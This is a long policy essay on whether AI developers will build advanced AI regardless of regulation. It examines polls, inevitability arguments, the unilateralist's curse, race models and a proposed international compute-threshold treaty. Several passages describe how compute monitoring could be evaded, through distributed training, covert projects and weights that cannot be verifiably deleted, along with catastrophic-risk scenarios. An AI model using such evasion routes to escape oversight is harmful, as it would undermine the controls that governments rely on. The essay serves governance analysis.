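# Will Unregulated AI Developers Race Ahead Whatever Society Prefers, and What Follows for Governance?

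## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is improving quickly, and most Americans tell pollsters that it is improving too quickly. Governments could respond by licensing developers, capping the size of the systems that companies build, requiring safety tests before release, or agreeing with other governments to hold back. A common objection is that these measures would achieve little because someone else would carry on. In American politics, that someone is usually China. President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown because he says it would give China an advantage, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported. But by then, leaders of some of the companies at the frontier (the most capable AI models at a given time) were asking for a slowdown.

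If the reply is right, it defeats nearly every rule, whatever its merits. Two terms will help test it. A *pocket of unregulated development* is a developer or place that builds advanced AI outside rules most others accept, and that is small compared with the world's AI effort. A *slower regulated zone* is a country or bloc whose rules make AI development or use slower there than elsewhere.

### The argument in four premises

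People usually make the argument in a sentence, which hides how much it assumes. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Some actors want to build advanced AI whatever everyone else decides.
2. Those actors can reach the frontier, or come close to it.
3. Other people cannot find those actors, or can find them but cannot stop them.
4. What those actors build affects everyone, including people in places that chose to go slower.

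Therefore rules elsewhere change little, and a slower regulated zone gives up the benefits of faster AI and gets nothing for them.

Any one of these could be false even if the others are true. The first is the easiest to accept today, but whether people want a technology depends on its price and on how much they fear it. A government that came to think a technology might kill its own citizens could stop wanting it. The second is false if small actors can't get the chips, money and skilled people they need. The third combines two claims, that rule-breakers are hard to find and that they are hard to stop. A company that breaks the rules in public may be hard to stop even though it is easy to find. Police could stop a secret laboratory fairly easily once they found it, but finding it is hard.

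Premise 4 is true of some harms and false of others. A country that bars software from deciding welfare claims protects its claimants no matter what a laboratory abroad is doing. But a model that helps people make biological weapons can endanger people abroad, because the weapons can cross borders. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he accepts premise 4 outright for the most dangerous systems, and concludes from it that restraint must be global and that states must be able to check on one another. Someone who accepts that "it affects everyone" might either give up on rules or want a treaty, so the premise on its own favours neither side.

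The argument requires all four premises to be true of the same actor. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an independent four-in-five chance of being true of a particular actor. All four then hold with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Believers in the argument can fairly reply that the world contains many actors and only one has to succeed. If fifty actors each had a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. But that calculation assumes the actors' chances are independent, when nearly all of them would need chips from the same few factories, so whatever blocks one is likely to block most of the others.

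Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. An actor may still succeed, but five years late or with a much weaker system, and the rules that held it back may have been worth having. The claim that rules "change little" requires the further assumption that delay is worth little.

### Four different actors

The "someone" in "someone will do it anyway" may be a rival great power, a small permissive country, a defiant company, or a hidden or loosely organised group. These actors differ in nearly every way that matters for the four premises.

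For the United States the rival great power is China, and for China it is the United States. Barnett describes the two as the main developers of AI and the dominant geopolitical powers. China has its own AI companies and engineers, and no outside government can shut them down, so premises 1 and 2 look strong, as does the "cannot stop" half of premise 3. But China is one of the two centres of AI development, not a small pocket of it, and its leaders can negotiate, sign an agreement and demand something in return. If China races ahead, the two main parties have failed to make a deal, which is a different problem from smaller developers escaping a deal the two have made. The excellent models built by Chinese laboratories also don't show what a country with one data centre could do.

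A small permissive country has territory, electricity and the right to write its own laws. It usually has to import the chips, and often the engineers, so in practice it hosts foreign companies. Most AI chips are in American data centres, though Barnett notes that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Barnett thinks outsiders could perhaps manage a few such states through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force, so long as those states have not already accumulated a lot of untracked hardware. A state or company that openly refuses to join an agreement is a *holdout*.

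A defiant company is always in some government's jurisdiction. That government can reach its offices, bank accounts, staff and machines, so how long the company can go on defying the rules depends mostly on whether the government objects, and it may not. Barnett expects AI companies to grow in political and economic power and to lobby against restraint. If a company wins over its own government, it should be treated as part of a permissive country or a great power, and the evidence about those applies instead.

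The last kind of actor includes covert projects and loose networks. A *covert project* is prohibited development carried out in secret, whether inside or outside an agreement. A loose network, such as volunteers who pool their computers over the internet, may operate openly, but it has no leader to bargain with and no office to close. Secrecy and looseness both make an actor harder to stop, and both tend to keep it small. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can push the frontier forward, so even a government might have trouble recruiting them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

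Much of the argument's force comes from switching between these kinds of actor. The speaker has China in mind when claiming that the actor can reach the frontier, and a basement laboratory in mind when claiming that nobody can find it. Some real actors do combine both traits. A great power could sign an agreement and then run a covert project with a great power's budget, which may be the worst case for anyone checking compliance. Still, the combination has to be argued for separately, because evidence for each trait alone doesn't show that one actor has both.

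### How developers make and run a frontier model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the software that uses them. To train a model, the developer feeds it huge quantities of text and other data, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The operations run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers install by the thousand in data centres and wire together to work on one job. Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train.

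Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is far lighter work. The weights no longer change, and the chips only have to pass each request through them. A single cluster of a few GPUs can run the model that took 100,000 to train. (A company with millions of customers needs a great many such clusters. A small group with one purpose does not.)

Training is therefore the stage that outsiders can look for, because it takes a large site and rare equipment. A small number of factories make virtually all the high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for advanced memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. The finished weights are much more compact. Those of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training also leaves many copies behind, because developers spread the weights across different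 machines and save versions as they go. If a developer promised to delete a dangerous model, other governments would have no reliable way to confirm the deletion, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and modify these *open-weight* models, and in practice nobody can recall them. This changes what a small actor needs for premise 2 to hold. A group that could never afford to train a frontier model can start from a published one, so how close it gets to the frontier depends on how far published models lag behind.

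*Algorithmic progress* means better methods that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The estimates that Barnett cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. If the yearly factor is *g* and a capability takes *C* operations to train today, then after *t* years it takes *C*/*g*ᵗ. A thousandfold reduction would take a little over six years if *g* is 3 and about twenty months if *g* is 60. A government could build institutions in six years but would struggle to in twenty months. The formula applies to a fixed level of capability, however. The leading developers use the better methods too, and on far more chips, so progress that brings last year's frontier within a small actor's reach may leave this year's as far away as before.

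A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule might be a duty to report, a safety test or, in the international regime that Barnett examines, a prohibition. Compute appeals to regulators because they can estimate it in advance, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. According to Barnett, a threshold works only if advanced models require large clusters that governments monitor and the models that people can train below the threshold stay harmless. Distributed training, in which many small clusters in different places share one job, threatens the first condition, and algorithmic progress threatens both. As algorithms improve, governments have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters. Barnett thinks the approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough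 to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The line between training and running a model is also less clear than it was. "Reasoning" models do better when they run for longer, so some of their ability comes from compute used after training. And a model that could do AI research might produce rapid algorithmic progress just by running, on hardware that a training threshold does not cover.

### What the public wants

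The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 American adults online and by telephone between September 24 and 28, 2026, about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent thought the pace was too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent too slow, with a sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was too fast.

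Other polls found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February 2026 that 63 percent thought AI was advancing "too quickly," 19 percent "at about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly," while 16 percent were not sure. The "not sure" option seems to have drawn mostly from people who would otherwise have chosen "about the right pace" or "too slowly," though the polls were seven months apart and used different samples. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent said "too fast."

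People can think AI development is going too fast without wanting to ban it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, offered adults four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Forty-seven percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Opinion may have shifted in a year, but support for a pause is unlikely to have fallen by half. More likely, many people will agree to a pause when a pollster proposes one but will choose a milder option when offered one.

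The polls also show little about what people would give up for more careful AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time even if that delays breakthroughs, while 23 percent preferred speed even if it led to mistakes. But a delay is hardly a sacrifice for someone who already thinks AI is going too fast, and these questions do not mention lower pay or more expensive services.

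The closest thing to a direct test of the "someone else" argument is a Fox News poll of registered voters from December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. But in the AP-NORC poll, a little under half of adults rated competition with China as extremely or very important, so a good many people want both to be careful and to stay ahead.

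British opinion is similar but differs in emphasis. King's College London found majority support for close regulation of AI firms even if it slows development. The study surveyed 2,000 UK adults, along with separate samples of students, young people and employers, between April 16 and 29, 2026, according to Alqiyady's *From Unemployment to Civil Unrest*. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, said in a statement quoted in Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better. An older British poll from the Center for Data Innovation (2024) is consistent with her view. A ban on new AI research was the only policy it tested that more people called a bad idea than a good one.

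Many people who want restraint also doubt that it will happen. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI regardless. A majority also backed the pause, so some respondents must have held both views.

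## The case that someone will build it anyway

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make one of the boldest cases for inevitability. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who studies how governments could restrain AI.) They founded Mechanize, a start-up that says it aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but can't keep it from reaching the bottom. They argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. A commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but it deserves a careful check because the company benefits if talented people believe it.

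### The argument from the history of invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues take such cases to show that an invention follows quickly once the things it depends on exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The argument long predates the AI boom. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, drew on a list of parallel inventions that credits the steamboat to five people and the electric railway to six. If several people are always about to make the same discovery, a law that stops one of them does little to prevent it.

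Such lists prove that simultaneous discovery happens, but not that it is common. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of perhaps 2.5 percent over a project's life. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, separate teams had done the same work on 2.9 percent of proteins. Between 1998 and 2014, American patent examiners decided only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications. If the chance that someone else publishes a given idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody else will have published it after twenty years is 54 to 67 percent.

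The same evidence supports Mechanize's case when the idea is AI, which is not a typical idea. Typical ideas are easy to lose, but ideas that look important in advance attract many researchers. In structural biology, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for twenty years is 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is fairly robust, while the branches and twigs are not. The trunk may be robust partly because, as Clancy suggests in another review, many different paths probably lead to the same few regularities in nature.

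That supports the claim that somebody would have built powerful AI, but it fits poorly with the stronger claim that humanity will develop the same technologies in roughly the same order and way. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the topics of their papers drifted further apart each year. After the Cold War, the mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

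The other historical argument concerns societies that developed in isolation. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Luke Drago replied to their essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He has a business interest of his own, having co-founded a company that builds AI models for individual users. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used wheels for transport, even though handcarts don't need horses. The Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto their backs instead of having them pull carts. Many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states and coordinated in other ways.

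Someone could answer that wheels and states eventually spread everywhere. Drago calls that unfalsifiable, and adds that a technology can spread from its inventors without everyone inventing it. For AI policy, a simpler problem is that the argument allows gaps of centuries, so a government can't use it to judge whether it could delay a technology by ten years.

### When bans fail

Barnett and colleagues admit that people have held some technologies back. They argue that restraint is easy when a good substitute exists, as coal and gas do for nuclear power, or when the benefits are slow to arrive, as with human cloning. They expect restraint to fail when a technology gives whoever adopts it a quick, large advantage that nothing else can provide. Their main example is nuclear weapons, and they add a few others, such as strong encryption.

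They think advanced AI meets this test better than almost anything. Machines could in principle do any task, so AI could raise productivity everywhere, and a country that refused it would fall far behind. They also expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone having to be there.

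Drago objects that Mechanize's claim began as a law about technology in general and was narrowed to technologies with a decisive advantage. That is fair, but the narrower claim is the one that matters for AI, so the change does little to weaken Mechanize's argument. His charge of circularity is harder to answer. If people give up a technology, a determinist can always say that it can't have been decisive. A determinist could avoid this by defining in advance what counts as quick, large and irreplaceable, and then checking the claim against historical cases, including those that seem to contradict it. Mechanize instead picked a handful of examples for its essay.

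Whether a technology has a substitute also depends partly on earlier choices. For a long time, nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price. Governments and investors funded wind and solar power before it made commercial sense, and it now competes. Drago hopes for something similar in AI, with tools that make people more productive and systems that excel at narrow problems. If that worked, it would show that people can choose among kinds of AI, but not that they can do without advanced AI, because the substitutes he has in mind are also advanced AI.

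Drago's point about talent applies more directly to small developers. Money doesn't reliably buy the few researchers who can advance the frontier. He says Meta offered a billion dollars to one researcher, who refused. This suggests that the choices of a few hundred people can affect the pace of AI development, at least until AI can do most of the research itself.

The argument also treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed, even though human institutions have grown a great deal in size and reach. A civilisation that could make decisions as a whole would be able to pass up a tempting technology even if every earlier civilisation had failed to. Humanity might not develop that ability in time. Whether it does depends on how fast institutions can improve compared with AI, which we can't learn from historical examples such as the telephone.

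Barnett and colleagues rule out forgoing a technology entirely, but they concede that delaying it or regulating its use "may be possible." This concession matters more than any of the above, because delay and regulation are most of what people who want slower AI are asking for.

### Arriving eventually

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had given a more careful version of this idea years earlier in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), which calls it the *technological completion conjecture*. It holds that, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, and not particular devices, such as the biplane. The argument is that general progress makes neglected problems easier. A capability that would take a huge programme to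 develop today may take only a tiny effort after another century of better instruments and theory, and by then someone will make that effort.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of work. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while the rest of science continues. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop before the capability is developed.

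The conjecture covers very little of what governments decide. It does not predict the order in which capabilities arrive, when they arrive, or whether anyone uses them. Bostrom observes that a distant outcome can be easier to predict than a near one. For example, it may be clear where a traveller will be five hours into a trip even if nobody knows where she will be after one.

The claim that someone will build it eventually is therefore different from the claim that nothing can change when it arrives, who builds it or what safeguards it has. The argument against regulation requires the second claim, but nearly all the evidence supports only the first. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, illustrates the difference with the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern its colonies for ever, so they would have become independent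 in any case. Canada and Australia did so gradually and peacefully, while in India independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

The same reply also grants that children will die if medical progress slows, and Barnett and colleagues say that automation could bring cures that extend billions of lives. That is a serious reason to want AI sooner, but it is an argument about what is desirable, and it only makes sense if people can affect the timing. If an engineer can bring automation forward by joining Mechanize, then automation will arrive a little later without that engineer. Drago compares this to Marx, who held that history guaranteed a revolution but still wrote a pamphlet to help start one.

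The determinist has a good reply. One developer can speed up AI development alone, but slowing it down requires almost everybody.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) presents a simple model of that asymmetry. Several actors can each carry out a project that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, and each estimates the project's value with some error. If the project is harmful, most will see that and hold back, but it takes only one to go ahead, so the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. For example, many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits in 1859. Thomas Austin thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and rabbits went on to damage large areas of farmland.

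Let *p* be the chance that any one actor wrongly judges the project worth doing, and *N* the number of actors who could do it. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is 5 percent, this probability is 40 percent for ten actors and 99 percent for a hundred. If *p* is 0.5 percent, it is 5 percent for ten actors and 39 percent for a hundred.

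The size of *p* depends on how bad the project is compared with the spread of people's errors. Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution. If the project's true value is one standard deviation below zero, each actor has about a 16 percent chance of misjudging it as worthwhile, and with four actors the odds that at least one does so are roughly even. If it is two standard deviations below zero, *p* drops to 2.3 percent, and even with ten actors the chance is only 21 percent. Better evidence about a danger can also lower *p*, because it shrinks the errors.

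This formula is probably the best short argument that somebody will build dangerous AI, but it is easy to overstate. *N* includes only actors who are able to build it. If a hundred groups would like to train a frontier model but only three have the chips, *N* is three, and with *p* at 5 percent the formula gives 14 percent, not 99. Anything that makes training more expensive reduces *N*, while algorithmic progress and open weights increase it.

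The actors all depend on a few chip factories, which breaks the formula's assumption that they are independent and can change the result a lot. Suppose there is an even chance that chip controls stop every small actor and an even chance that they fail, in which case each actor goes ahead with probability 10 percent. The average *p* is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of a hundred actors goes ahead is now 50 percent instead of 99, and another thousand actors would hardly change it. A shared obstacle therefore limits the risk in a way the simple formula leaves out. Shared enthusiasm would also break the assumption, since actors who read the same optimistic papers tend to make the same mistake.

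The value of *p* depends on developers' incentives. Real developers are not pure altruists, and they may expect profit or power from a project they know to be bad for everyone else, which raises *p*. The prospect of prison, or of losing access to chips, lowers it. Cutting *p* from 5 percent to 0.5 percent reduces the risk from ten actors by a factor of about eight.

Given enough time, someone may still do it. Suppose *p* is the yearly chance that each of ten capable actors goes ahead. If *p* is 5 percent, then after about sixteen months it is more likely than not that at least one has done so. If *p* is 0.5 percent, that takes nearly fourteen years.

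Actors can also correct for the curse by themselves. Anyone about to act alone should ask why everybody else with the same option has declined it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true values of projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of one. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, for an estimate above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* goes further and argues that it is a mistake to think the curse afflicts agents as such. That is true, but not very reassuring about a developer who thinks everyone else is timid or who is motivated by money.

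Laws can also counter the curse within a country, since they take the decision away from its most optimistic person. But the problem returns between countries, because even if every developer obeys its own national law, the project goes ahead wherever the government thinks best of it. The curse also works in reverse. If a treaty to restrain AI needed every signatory to ratify it, the government that thought worst of the treaty could block it for all of them. Such a treaty would be easy to block for the same reason that AI is hard to stop, which is that one government's decision is enough.

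### How racing affects safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that somebody is certain to build powerful AI and ask how careful the winner of the race will be.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first such system. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than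 on cutting corners.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with more teams or more enmity, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

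The other two cases take longer to derive. Working all three formulas through with *μ* set at 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

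Surprisingly, knowledge about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting precautions. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay in front. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats a large field. And if skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

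Somebody builds the AI in every cell of that table, yet the chance of disaster ranges from zero to two-thirds. So even someone who is sure AI is coming should care how many teams are racing and how much they fear one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them.

The percentages mean little, since they depend on a value of *μ* that nobody can measure. The model also leaves out most of what regulation does, because no team can drop out and no government can punish anyone. Every team draws its capability from the same range, so a fifth team is as likely to win as the first. Unregulated developers far behind the leaders would put much less pressure on them than the fifth team does in the model. Whether real AI developers face these incentives at all is also in dispute.

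The result about knowledge is a problem for anyone who wants an agreement, because governments that inspect one another's laboratories will learn who is close behind. But secrecy makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, and without trust governments may not agree to inspections.

### Inevitability as a belief

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that technical knowledge can't settle whether AI is coming whatever people do, because the answer depends on a reading of history. Anyone certain that AI will transform society must also be certain that non-biological intelligence is possible, that long-run trends will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Forecasters who fit curves to the past, including sceptics, have a mixed record. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected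 it to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it passed 90 percent.

AI has improved so much since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 that it is now much harder to doubt that machines can match people at difficult intellectual work. But their point about history still holds. This rapid progress happened under heavy investment and light regulation, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen under other conditions.

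A society might have plenty of say over how it uses AI and still be unable to prevent its invention. Rejecting technological determinism, the idea that technology alone shapes society, therefore doesn't refute the inevitability argument, though some scholars would quickly dismiss the argument on those grounds. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, say that researchers who study technology and society have conclusively rejected determinism. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* complains that AI's critics, as well as the people who build it, talk as if it were out of control.

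Fisher and Severini observe that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. A government that thinks its rival is bound to build a powerful system has a reason to build one first, and the rival sees this and draws the same conclusion. If AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most tasks) does become inevitable, they think it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This doesn't explain everything, since some developers would continue for the money even if they expected nobody to follow. It fits governments better, especially those that are hurrying mainly because they fear a rival.

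Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who was in this position. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that other scientists were running similar experiments, and he decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's own bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after realising that he had overestimated how close Germany was to a weapon.

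## The case that governments can stop it together

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, asked why people who feared that AI might kill everyone so rarely tried to slow it down. They often answered that China, Facebook or someone else less careful would carry on regardless. She thought they were holding this plan to a stricter standard than their own. They had spent more than a decade trying to design a machine that could take over the world but would choose to be good, and it isn't obvious that persuading governments and companies to wait is any harder.

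She also criticised people for treating any pressure as if it were unlimited. They count a delay as no delay if it can't last forever, and call a rule worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. And she thought they pictured coordination too narrowly, as a world treaty that everyone wants to break. Hardly anyone eats sand, and this takes no treaty, because eating sand is bad for the person who does it. If building advanced AI is likely to kill the builder, good information about the danger could prevent much of what a treaty would prevent, though not all of it, since some people will misjudge the danger and others have unusual values.

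### Whether AI is really a race

How much information alone would help depends on what each side stands to gain by building. Grace examined this with some simple games. In a classic arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side that ends up with more weapons than its rival takes everything the rival has, worth 10. Each side is better off building whether or not the other builds, so both build, and each ends up 1 unit poorer without gaining an advantage.

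Now suppose the system they are building might destroy them both. If either side builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which each side loses 10, the same amount a side loses if its rival wins. Winning with an unsafe system is then slightly worse than losing, because building also takes 1 from the winner's payoff. If there is no disaster, the payoffs are the same as before. A side that builds alone can expect −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 9 − 20*p*. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each can expect −1 − 10*p*. A side that holds back while its rival builds loses 10 whether or not there is a disaster.

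| Chance of disaster | Build, rival holds back | Hold back, rival holds back | Build, rival builds | Hold back, rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0 | −2 | −10 | Build whatever the rival does |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Copy the rival |
| 95% | −10 | 0 | −10.5 | −10 | Hold back whatever the rival does |

If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, building alone beats holding back only when 9 − 20*p* is above zero, or when *p* is below 45 percent. Building against a rival who also builds beats holding back only when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, or when *p* is below 90 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each side wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If a side thinks its rival will build with probability *r*, it should hold back only if *r* is below 2 − 0.9/*p*. When *p* is 50 percent, that limit is 20 percent, so a government would still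 build unless it was more than 80 percent sure that its rival wouldn't.

An agreement would help both sides at the lower odds too. At 10 percent, each side gets −2 if both build and 0 if both keep the agreement. But each would gain 7 by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so it would need inspections and penalties strong enough to cancel that gain.

Grace says she made these numbers up, and the results depend on them. She reported that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, well inside the range where building is the better choice in this game. But the game treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction were ten times as bad, a loss of 100 units, building alone would be worthwhile only while *p* was below about 8 percent. A side whose rival was already building would still do best to build at any risk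 up to 90 percent, provided its own project added no danger. If each project carried its own separate risk, that limit would drop to about 9 percent. A country considering racing should therefore ask whether a second project would make disaster more likely or only change who causes it.

Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between capability and safety. In one example, an unsafe system has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and a side that puts all its effort into safety is certain to lose the race. That is still the side's best move, because the winning rival gets half the benefit of its safety work. The result would change if the rival ignored the research.

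In *Time* the following year, Grace compared the world to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person sprints because someone else might sprint less carefully, and the ice may break under all of them. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes how people behave from what their situation rewards. If several cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates, that doesn't show the horses contain treasure.

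That is a good reply to anyone who takes the speed of AI companies as proof that speed is in their interest. But the players' beliefs about the odds matter more than the true odds for predicting what will happen. A leader who puts *p* at 2 percent will race even if the true figure is 60 percent. Private stakes also differ from public ones. Most people would lose little if Meta beat Microsoft, but the researchers and investors involved might care a great deal.

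### The proposed agreement

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of a treaty that would stop the race. The treaty is meant to delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades.

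Scher and colleagues accept much of the "someone will build it" argument as a forecast of what happens without a global agreement. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want the agreement to cover everyone, while the founders of Mechanize treat a similar forecast as a reason to go faster.

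Any state could join, but the United States and China would be in charge. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly all other states, partly through pressure and partly because generally only members could buy AI chips. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

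The central rules are compute thresholds:

| Training compute (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Ban |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times the limit. Sixteen H100s (the Nvidia chip used as the standard unit) would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would pass 10²⁴ in under three hours. Scher and colleagues chose their limits for the algorithms of mid-2025. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Peter Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability has since fallen by about three quarters, so negotiators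 starting now would probably want lower limits.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and house it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Companies could keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

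To keep algorithmic progress from making the thresholds less effective, members would also ban or control research on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on splitting training among unmonitored clusters, and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary here.

Much AI activity would stay legal. People could keep using existing models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and factories could keep making AI chips. Researchers could work on medical diagnosis, new drugs, climate models and robots for particular jobs. The technical body could also let developers exceed the training limit for uses such as self-driving cars.

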